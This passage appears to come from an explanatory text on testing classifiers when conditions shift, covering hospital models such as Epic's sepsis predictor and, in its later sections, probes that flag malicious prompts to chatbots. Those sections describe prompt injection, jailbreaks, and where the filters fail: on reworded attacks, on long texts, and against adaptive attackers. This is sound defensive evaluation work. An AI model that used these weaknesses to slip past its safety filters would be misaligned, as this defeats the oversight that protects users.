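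The average of the ten runs at the fifth hospital has a standard error of only 2 points ($6.4/\sqrt{10}$), so 70.3% is a fairly precise estimate for this network at this hospital. But a hospital installs one trained model, and a single run could easily score 64% or 77%. More runs would make the average more precise without providing any information about a sixth hospital. The wide spread between kinds of model that Miller and colleagues found on Camelyon17 also remained after they averaged each model over ten runs.

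Camelyon17 shows how large a loss can be, but it isn't a guide to the usual loss. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, and they admitted datasets to WILDS only if accuracy fell substantially under the shift. Much of the problem is known to come from differences in how laboratories stain tissue, and earlier researchers had closed the gap on similar data by varying the colours of the training images.

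### A sepsis model at nine hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, based on three sites.

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals in one network. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, obtained the separate results from them:

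| Hospital | Visits | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |

No hospital reached the lower end of Epic's range, and at hospital A the model was barely better than guessing. Each hospital contributed so many visits that the 95% interval for its AUC extends at most about 0.02 either way, so sampling error does not explain these differences. Testing another 100,000 patients at these nine hospitals would therefore barely improve a forecast of the model's AUC at a tenth.

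According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Very sick patients may show many of the signs of sepsis without having it. The table partly fits this explanation, since the two hospitals with the most sepsis had the lowest AUCs. But hospital H had a typical share of sepsis and an AUC of only 0.60, and nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of three related factors.

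Patel and colleagues combined these results with two studies from the University of Michigan and estimated an average AUC of 0.65. A developer's own results are not always so optimistic. For another Epic model, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, the average was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's three sites. But for a third, which predicts death, the average was 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89.

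### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. For each system, they found the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
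|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But none of the sites was a held-out condition, because each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The AUCs therefore resemble the diagonal of a train–test matrix, with a slightly different model in each cell. They are good evidence for a hospital that will make the same adjustment. Wong and colleagues note that they cannot assess how the model performs without it.

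The model's own alerts may also have raised the scores a little. A patient counted as a sepsis case only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. The share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably when the new version came into use, which makes a large effect less likely.

The thresholds vary more than the AUCs. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the AUC would not have shown this. A hospital therefore needs local data to set its threshold, even if it trusts the model's ranking of patients.

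### Why no model is validated once and for all

Medical researchers often call a model "validated" after it does well at one hospital outside its training data. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that no test can justify this label, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

A model's AUC can be lower in a new group of patients even if the model works as before, because patients who are more alike are harder to rank. In a test of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. After adjustment for differences between the original and new patients, it was 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from those differences.

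One network detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients of similar age, weight and history, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. Much of the network's performance apparently came from shortcuts based on circumstances that vary between hospitals. The definition of the label can also vary. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that one model's results within a single health system depended substantially on how the researchers defined sepsis.

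Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated the risk. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the true rate was 4.1%. By 2011, it predicted 7.6% when the true rate was 2.8%. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no clear trend, so a year-by-year test that reported only AUC would have missed this growing error. Using a model can also make its predictions wrong, because doctors who act on a warning may prevent the event.

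They also criticise the common rule that a model passes if the 95% interval from the new test includes the original score. This rule makes it easier for a model to pass when the test is small, a mistake that a non-inferiority margin prevents.

Van Calster and colleagues would find good results from tens of varied hospitals reassuring, though not a guarantee for the next one. They don't dismiss such strong evidence by calling the model "never validated", a phrase that, taken literally, applies to any claim about the future. They advise measuring how much accuracy varies between places, testing the model locally before using it, and continuing to monitor it. One study they cite measured this variation for a model that predicts death from COVID-19. Across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, the average AUC was 0.77, and the range to expect in a new group was 0.63 to 0.87.

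### From four sites to a fifth

Such a range is called a prediction interval, and a simple version takes only a few lines. Suppose a finished classifier scores 92, 90, 88 and 82% at four hospitals that played no part in its training. The mean is 88% and the standard deviation $s$ is 4.3 points. With $k$ sites, a 95% interval for the mean over all hospitals is

$$\bar a \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}} = 88 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{4.3}{2},$$

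or about 81 to 95%. The multiplier $t$ is 3.18, not the usual 1.96, because four scores are a poor basis for estimating the spread.

This interval is useful to a health ministry that will install the classifier everywhere and cares about the average. A single hospital needs an interval for its own accuracy:

$$\bar a \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}} = 88 \pm 3.18 \times 4.3 \times 1.12.$$

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new hospital's own distance from the mean, and the $1/k$ accounts for the error in estimating the mean. The interval runs from about 73% to 103%, capped at 100% in practice. The data are therefore compatible with a score of 73% at a fifth hospital, even though all four tested hospitals scored above 80%.

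With 20 hospitals and the same mean and spread, the interval would be about 79 to 97%. It narrows mostly because the multiplier falls to 2.09. Even with thousands of hospitals, the interval would still be about 80 to 96%, because accuracy would still vary that much between hospitals. To narrow it further, a developer would have to make the classifier's accuracy more consistent across hospitals or find out in advance which hospitals it suits.

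In the real cases, the formula gives wide intervals for a new site. For the first sepsis model, the nine AUCs have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The interval for the mean is 0.60 to 0.71, but the interval for a tenth hospital is 0.49 to 0.82, which runs from guessing to near the top of Epic's range. For the second version, the four AUCs give an interval from 0.71 to the maximum of 1 for another health system that makes the same local adjustment. The two new hospitals in Camelyon17 give an interval that covers every possible accuracy, because two scores are too few to estimate a spread.

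### Four passes out of four

Often a tester only needs to know whether a classifier is good enough. The tester sets a minimum accuracy in advance, say 80%, and counts how many sites reach it. In the invented example, all four sites do.

If a share $p$ of all hospitals would fail, the chance that $k$ randomly chosen ones all pass is $(1-p)^k$. The largest share that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

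$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}.$$

| Sites tested, all passing | Share of sites that may still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

Four passes out of four are therefore compatible with failure at up to 53% of hospitals. If one of the four had failed, the limit would be about 75%. To support a claim that the classifier works at 95% of hospitals, a study would need 59 passes without a failure, far more sites than the studies above included.

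The pass–fail bound requires no assumption about the shape of the spread, but it doesn't account for how far above the pass mark each site scored. Scores of 92, 90, 88 and 82% count the same as four scores of 99%. The prediction interval uses the actual scores, but it requires a further assumption.

### Random sites and hand-picked ones

Both calculations assume that the tested hospitals are a random sample of those where people will use the classifier. The prediction interval also assumes that accuracies are roughly normally distributed across hospitals. Four scores are too few to check this, and the upper limit of 103% shows that it cannot be exactly right. Repeating the calculation with the log-odds, $\ln\left(a/(1-a)\right)$, keeps the limits between 0 and 100% and gives 65 to 97%. We can't tell from the data which scale is better, but the choice changes the lower limit by about 8 points.

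The interval also depends on how many patients each hospital tested. With 200 patients per hospital, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so part of the observed 4.3 is noise. The interval is therefore a forecast of the next hospital's score on a test of 200 patients. True accuracy would vary somewhat less between hospitals.

Sampling hospitals at random matters most, and testers rarely do it. The nine hospitals in the sepsis study belong to one network and may share procedures, so they may differ less than nine hospitals drawn from the whole country. The interval of 0.49 to 0.82 could therefore be too narrow for a hospital outside the network. By contrast, accuracy at the most distinctive hospital in Camelyon17 is probably lower than it would be at a typical new hospital.

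A hand-picked grid of noise levels has the same weakness. As with the radio signals, the mean depends on which levels the tester includes, and so does the standard deviation. The tester can still calculate an interval, but there is no reason to expect 95% of future conditions to fall inside it. For a scale such as noise, it is better to measure accuracy along the scale and estimate how often each level will occur in use.

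Leave-one-condition-out scores also break the assumption of independence, because each comes from a different model and any two of these models share most of their training data. An interval based on the scores is therefore only approximate. The scores can still show how uneven performance is, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend the design for this purpose.

If testers can't sample hospitals at random, they can at least describe the ones they used and limit their claim to similar hospitals. For the first sepsis model, that would mean reporting results separately for hospitals with many very sick patients.

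### How many hospitals a learner needs

The pass–fail bound applies to one finished classifier, tested at hospitals that were not used to develop it. Training takes more hospitals because it chooses among many candidate classifiers, and some will do well at the training hospitals by luck. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, each of which fails at 5% of all hospitals. Each has about a 5% chance of passing at all of 59 randomly chosen hospitals, so about 50 candidates will do so. A developer would need up to 194 hospitals to have less than a 5% chance that any candidate passes at all of them.

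Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization*, worked out a general theory of this problem. They assume that nature draws conditions at random from some distribution $P$, and that at least one candidate does reasonably well under all of them. The learner sees data from a few conditions and must produce a classifier $h$ that satisfies

$$\Pr_{D \sim P}\left[\text{err}_D(h) \le \tau\right] \ge 1-\gamma,$$

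where $\text{err}_D(h)$ is its error rate under condition $D$. With $\tau = 30\%$ and $\gamma = 5\%$, for example, the error rate must be at most 30% at 95% of hospitals.

This is stricter than requiring a low average error. As they point out, an average error of 25% could mean 0% error at three quarters of the hospitals and 100% at the rest. Their method therefore chooses the candidate with the lowest error at its worst training hospital.

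The number of hospitals required depends on how independently the candidates can succeed or fail at different hospitals. Suppose an error below 20% counts as good and one above 30% counts as bad. Dwork, Hu and Shao call a set of hospitals shattered if the candidates include one for every possible pattern of good and bad across the set. For two hospitals, this means one candidate is good at both, one is good only at the first, one is good only at the second, and one is bad at both. Success at the first hospital is then no evidence of success at the second.

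The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest shattered set, and the number of training hospitals needed grows roughly in proportion to it. If all the hospitals are similar enough, the dimension is 1, no matter how complex the candidates are. In general, it is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the gap between good and bad (10 points in the example) and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way.

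This explains why ten very different hospitals may be too few, while three similar ones may be enough. It rarely gives a developer a usable number, because large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions and nobody knows the shattering dimension for real hospitals.

### The benchmark set

The assumption of random sampling is the weak point here too, since hospitals that share data are often large and well funded. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) drop this assumption and ask what they can promise a remote hospital if an opponent may choose both the training hospitals and the new one.

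Each training hospital rules out the candidates whose error there exceeds some limit $\beta$. The candidates that survive at every training hospital form the benchmark set, $B$. Without further assumptions, the training data provide no reason to prefer one survivor to another at the new hospital. The learner can therefore promise only to do about as well as the worst of them:

$$\text{err}_{\text{new}}(\hat f) \le \max_{f \in B}\ \text{err}_{\text{new}}(f) + \varepsilon,$$

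where $\hat f$ is the trained classifier and $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for limited data.

In the invented example below, three rules for detecting tumours have these error rates, and $\beta$ is 10%.

| Rule relies on | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the cells | 8% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Colour of the stain | 4% | 35% | 6% | 45% |
| Marks from the scanner | 5% | 7% | 38% | 40% |

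With data from hospital A alone, all three rules remain possible, and the error at the new hospital is guaranteed to be at most 45%. Adding data from hospital B, which uses a different stain, rules out the colour rule and lowers the limit to 40%. Adding data from hospital C, which has a different scanner, rules out the scanner rule and lowers the limit to 9%.

A hundred hospitals identical to A would rule out nothing that A has not already ruled out, so the limit would stay at 45%. They would still raise the count in the pass–fail bound, which is another reason that bound needs randomly drawn sites. A hundred identical hospitals drawn at random would be evidence that different ones are rare, but if the hospitals were hand-picked, their similarity might only reflect how someone chose them.

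Adding hospitals can also increase the number of labelled examples the learner needs, which grows roughly as $kd$ if it checks the candidates at every one of $k$ hospitals. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu show that if a surviving candidate may fail at a small share $\gamma$ of the training hospitals, the number instead grows roughly as $d/\gamma$, however many hospitals there are. When $\gamma$ is 1%, this saves data only if there are at least about a hundred hospitals. The guarantee is also weaker, because more candidates survive and the worst of them may do worse at the new hospital.

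In the worst case, a labelled sample from the new hospital provably doesn't reduce the data needed from the others unless it is large enough to train a classifier by itself. Real hospitals are rarely the worst case, so a small sample can still help in practice, as in Camelyon17, where one extra slide raised accuracy by 12 points. A small sample can also be useful for testing, since measuring the accuracy of one finished classifier takes far less data than choosing among many.

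A developer cannot calculate the limit in the formula, because it depends on errors at a hospital from which the developer has no data. The limit is useful for choosing where to collect data next. Data from a hospital with a new scanner or stain can rule out shortcuts that data from a hospital similar to the existing ones would leave in place.

### Worst cases from a single dataset

Collecting data from many hospitals is expensive, and some tests would be unethical to run. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) proposed a way to look for a model's weaknesses using data the developer already has. The tester names some variables that may change (mutable variables, $W$) and some whose distribution must stay the same (immutable variables, $Z$). The software then searches the dataset for the group of patients of a chosen size on which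 the model does worst.

For example, a model may rely on a blood test that some hospitals order less often. The tester wants to know how it would do there with the same kinds of patients. The test order is then mutable and the patients' ages are immutable. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 patients, half of them young and half old, and doctors ordered the test for half of each group. The model has these invented error rates:

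| Patients | With the test | Without the test |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 4% | 10% |
| Old | 14% | 32% |

The overall error rate is 15%. To estimate the error rate at a hospital that never orders the test, the software holds age fixed by keeping half of the young patients and half of the old. It picks those without the test, and their error rate is 21%. If it could pick any 500 patients, it would pick the old ones, whose error rate is 23%, but that would estimate the error rate for an older group of patients.

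Keeping 75% of each age group instead gives 17%, in a group where a third of the patients had the test. Varying the share this way is something like a condition sweep over test-ordering rates, and it doesn't require a second hospital.

In general, let $q$ be the share of patients to keep and $\mu(W,Z)$ the model's expected loss for patients with given values of the variables. The loss may be the error rate or another measure of how wrong the model is. The worst-case loss is

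$$R_q = \sup_h\ \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[h(W,Z)\mid Z\right] = q,$$

where $h$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of each kind of patient that the software keeps. The condition on the right keeps the same share at every value of $Z$, which is how the ages stay fixed.

Real records have too many variables for a small table, so the software has to estimate $\mu$ with a second model. It divides the data into parts and predicts the loss in each part from the others. It selects the patients with the highest predicted losses among those with similar immutable variables. Finally, it averages the losses and corrects for prediction errors that could bias the result. When Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a real diagnostic model, the worst group under an unrestricted change in the patients had a very different age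 distribution from the full dataset, but the worst group under a change in test ordering did not.

The estimate depends on the tester's list of variables. In the example, it assumes that the model's error rate on old patients without the test would be 32% at the new hospital too. That could be wrong if doctors at the first hospital skip the test for patients who look healthy and do not record why. A hospital that never orders the test would then have sicker untested patients, and the model might do better or worse on them. The method also does not estimate how likely a real hospital is to be as bad as the worst case. A sample of hospitals can provide that estimate, and it includes changes nobody thought to list.

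The method also cannot test a situation that never occurs in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example that testers cannot reliably assess a model's performance in intensive care with data from an emergency department. With Camelyon17, a tester could give more weight to the most unusual slides from the three training hospitals, but if none of them is stained like the fifth hospital's, no weighting will show how the network handles that stain.

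## Filters for malicious prompts: leaving out whole datasets

Companies that run chatbots often use a filter, a classifier that reads each incoming text and labels it malicious or benign. Malicious texts include requests for dangerous information, attempts to make the chatbot ignore its safety rules, and instructions hidden in an email or web page that the chatbot processes. Some filters are separate programs that read the words. Others read the activations of the chatbot's language model, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text.

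A linear probe is the simplest filter of the second kind. It applies logistic regression to the activations, turning their weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function. As in the linear probing of CLIP, training leaves the language model itself unchanged. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.

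### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 public datasets into a set of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained linear probes on four open language models. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's input was 4,096 activations from the last layer at the end of the user's message.

Fomin first used five-fold cross-validation, which splits all the prompts at random into five parts and scores each part with a probe trained on the other four. The AUC was 0.996. On the official test sets that come with six of the datasets, it was 0.997. In both tests, every test prompt came from a dataset that was also in training. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time, a form of leave-one-condition-out testing, and the AUC over all the left-out prompts was 0.912. The chance that a malicious prompt scores below a benign one rose from 0.4% in cross-validation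 to 8.8%.

The gap between results from cross-validation and results on left-out datasets was 8.4 points for Llama, 8.0 for Google's Gemma-3-27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 for two small Qwen models from Alibaba. For the models other than Llama, Fomin chose the layer to read based on accuracy on the left-out datasets, so these gaps may be slightly too small.

The table gives the accuracy of the Llama probe on the six datasets with official test sets.

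| Dataset | Share malicious | Official test set | Dataset left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 points |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 points |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 points |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 points |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 points |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 points |

The deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap could easily be due to chance. The other test sets are too large for chance to explain their gaps. Results on a left-out dataset also depend on the language model. On InjecAgent, which contains only malicious prompts, the probe caught 98.9% of them with Llama and none with the smallest Qwen model.

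### How a dataset can give away the label

Fomin merged two similar datasets for these tests, which left 17. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. One of the benign datasets, Enron, consists of ordinary company emails, so a probe that recognises their layout can label them all benign without detecting signs of malice. This shortcut works perfectly in a random split but doesn't help with a dataset the probe wasn't trained on.

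Fomin tested whether activations reveal the dataset by training another classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, with only a few nonzero at once. It was right 89.1% of the time with the raw activations, compared with about 6% for guessing. The probes could therefore have used this shortcut, but these results don't show that they did.

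To look for signs of use, Fomin measured how much the weight of each feature depends on any single dataset. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$. The coefficient retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

For example, if a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets and 0.3 without Enron, its retention is at most 0.15. Fomin counts features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%. A genuine sign of an attack can also have low retention if only one dataset contains that kind of attack, because the feature will lose weight when the classifier is trained without that dataset.

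The evidence that these shortcuts cause the gap is weak. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier, its average AUC on left-out datasets that contain both kinds of prompt changed only from 0.867 to 0.866. The remaining features may carry the same information, or the 14 may never have mattered much. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

Datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts are a useful check, because recognising which dataset a prompt came from does not reveal its label. On five such datasets, the gap was still 12.5 points. Including a sixth, BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, raises it to 41.1. Fomin takes the gap on the five datasets as confirmation that single-class datasets are not the whole explanation. Other causes must contribute, such as phrases that mark malicious prompts in only one dataset, or differences between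 datasets in what counts as malicious.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and training a network to hide which dataset a prompt came from. They changed average accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset probably also help to identify malicious prompts. Accuracy on individual datasets changed much more than the average, rising 21 points on one and falling 34 on another.

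In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of shortcuts by changing the prompts. They trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset, so the dataset alone determined the label. Accuracy on new prompts from the same datasets was above 98%, and a simple word-counting classifier did nearly as well. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as benign. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had apparently learned the typical phrasing of the malicious datasets, although GPT-4o's own style may have made the reworded prompts look more benign.

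### Leakage or lost variety

Leaving out a dataset prevents leakage, but it also makes the training data less varied. If that dataset contains the only examples of some kind of attack, the probe never trains on that kind. The gap between the random-split and leave-one-dataset-out scores therefore reflects both leakage, which inflates the first, and less varied training data, which lowers the second. A company would normally train its final filter on all 18 datasets, so leave-one-dataset-out scores are pessimistic for the kinds of attack those datasets cover.

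Fomin provides some evidence on variety by leaving out whole categories of prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful content. The probe caught 71.1% of such requests on average when one of the two datasets was left out of training, but 44.6% when both were. Including a second dataset of the same kind therefore raised detection by 26.5 percentage points. For two other categories of attack, leaving out the whole category lowered detection by only about one point more than leaving out single datasets, so training on one dataset in these categories seems to have done very little to improve detection on the others.

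Comparing the two studies also suggests that more varied training data improves detection. Wang and colleagues, using Llama-3.1-8B and training on one malicious dataset, caught at most 41.7% of AdvBench prompts and 29.0% of HarmBench prompts. Fomin trained on 16 other datasets and caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. The studies also used different classifiers and benign data, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

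Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, found signs of both leakage and lost variety in a text-based filter. The filter was 100% accurate on a random split of 4,212 artificial prompts, but 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When three kinds of attack were left out of training, accuracy was 75.5% on a test set where labelling every prompt malicious would give 66.0%. Adding 24 examples of two of the missing kinds raised accuracy on part of the test set from 66.7% to 96.5%, while changing the size of the training set or the model had no similar effect, so most of the loss on that part came from the missing kinds of attack. But the 24 examples came from the same artificial source as the test prompts, so the filter may have learned that source's templates and might do worse on the same kinds of attack from elsewhere.

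Variety in the length of training texts can matter as much as variety in their content. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One type of probe missed 87.9% of attacks placed in very long texts when trained only on short prompts and conversations, but 1.3% when its training data included long texts.

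That solution made training 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues also changed the probe's design. The new probe averages its evidence over short stretches of text and uses the highest average, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute a short harmful passage. Even when trained without any long texts, it missed only 3.0% of the long attacks. As with the cyclic cumulants in the radio tests, a suitable design partly made up for the missing training data. But the same probe missed 42% of attacks that another language model had rewritten as stories.

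### Scores from different probes

A dataset with only malicious prompts has no AUC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds to get the AUC of 0.912. This also makes the figure harder to interpret, because each round trains a new probe, and one probe may give higher scores in general than another.

Suppose one probe scores a benign prompt 0.2 and a malicious one 0.4, and another scores a benign prompt 0.6 and a malicious one 0.8. Each ranks its own prompts perfectly. But in the pool, the malicious prompt at 0.4 ranks below the benign one at 0.6, so only three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. According to *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018), pooling can bias the AUC, often downwards. A company that installs a single probe would not have this problem.

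Leaving out a dataset that contains only one class makes a downward bias more likely. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) explains that removing examples of one class shifts the average training label towards the other. For example, without Mosscap's 10,114 malicious prompts, the malicious share of the training data falls from 47% to about 41%, which tends to lower those prompts' scores when they are tested. Fomin gave both classes equal total weight in training, which should offset part of this effect.

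The bias cannot explain the whole gap. One probe scores all the prompts in a given left-out dataset, yet the AUCs for the mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The accuracy losses in the table do not depend on pooling either, but they do depend on the 0.5 threshold. The best threshold varied from 0.01 for two datasets to 0.73 for another, so a poor threshold may account for some of the lost accuracy. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes another evaluation, Gate AI, that tests this directly by fixing one threshold and checking whether it still works on left-out datasets.

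### Catching attacks with few false alarms

Most prompts are harmless, so a filter that blocks even 5% of the harmless ones would annoy many users. David and Fomin (*Prompted to Discriminate*, 2026) therefore measured how many attacks a probe catches when it flags 1% of benign prompts. They again left out one dataset at a time, and compared the malicious prompts from each with the same pool of benign ones. Using the same pool makes the datasets easier to compare, although the scores still come from different probes.

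With Llama, the average AUC over nine datasets was 0.90, but the probes caught only 31% of the attacks at that false-alarm rate. On WildJailbreak, the AUC was 0.92 and the detection rate was 18%. David and Fomin then added a short instruction after each prompt that asked the language model to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised the average AUC by about 4 points and the detection rate by about 20 points, to 51%. A developer who looked only at the AUC would have underestimated both the problem and the improvement. The instruction helped much less with a Qwen model, where the AUC was already 0.94 without it.

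### Public datasets and real traffic

Like the hospitals, these 18 public datasets are not a random sample of the prompts a filter will receive. Even if we treat the six all-malicious datasets as a random sample, we can only roughly predict how many prompts the Llama probe would catch in a seventh. It caught between 42.8% and 98.9% of the prompts in each of the six, and the prediction interval for a seventh, calculated as for the hospitals above, runs from about 14% to 100%.

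In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested whether public benchmarks predict how filters perform in agents, which are language models that use tools such as calendars and databases. An agent's filter has to check the text each tool returns. The study covered 15 released filters and three benchmarks. One benchmark, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code, and the other two consist of tool outputs. The table shows the share of attacks that four of the filters caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

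| Filter | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (large version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated, with a Kendall correlation of 0.01, and the correlation between the two agent benchmarks was only 0.28. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so its 95.1% is close to a fixed-setting accuracy. The training data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. PIGuard detected these 52% of the time when they appeared inside tool outputs, compared with 56% for the nine texts that were not in its training data. Nine is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on the attack texts helped when the surrounding text changed.

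Filters can also raise more false alarms on unfamiliar benign text. The filter ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. If the agent stopped at every alarm, it would fail 69% of its tasks. False alarms were more predictable than detection, because filters that raised many on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other (a correlation of 0.67). A company can also measure a filter's false alarm rate on its own harmless traffic before installing it.

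None of these tests includes an attacker who adapts to the filter. A left-out dataset differs from the training data because someone else collected it for another purpose, whereas an attacker searches for prompts that the filter misses. An attacker who can try many wordings needs only one to pass, so the average detection rate on a left-out dataset overstates how well the filter would stop them. Kramár and colleagues write that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the filter.

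### Changing the language model

A probe also depends on the model whose activations it reads, and companies replace their models often. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four language models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. This is a fixed-model test like the one for bearings, with the language model as the condition that changes. On prompts from two sources not used in training, the change in AUC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053, so replacing the model did little harm.

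In the same test, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, a weakness that the AUC comparison alone would not have shown. When the model changed, the probes kept their accuracy partly because they still responded to alarming language. The result covers only direct successors of the original model, and a probe might fail on an unrelated one.

### An alarm for changed scores

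A company rarely has correct labels for new prompts, so it may not notice that its filter has become less accurate. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that needs only the filter's scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set and computes

$$D = \max_s \left|F_{\text{recent}}(s) - F_{\text{reference}}(s)\right|,$$

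where $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.2, for example, $D$ is at least 0.35. The alarm goes off when $D$ exceeds a threshold set on streams of harmless prompts.

Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source. Leong tested every combination of four filters, five kinds of change and two window sizes 20 times, for a total of 800 runs. In 694 runs (86.8%), the filter met the criterion for success: the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a separate harmless stream. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. In the other 106 runs, the alarm went off too early, on the harmless stream, or both. False-alarm rates on harmless streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5%, but these streams overlapped with those used to set the threshold. When the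 harmless prompts came from several sources, false alarms were more than five times as common unless Leong set the threshold on similar traffic.

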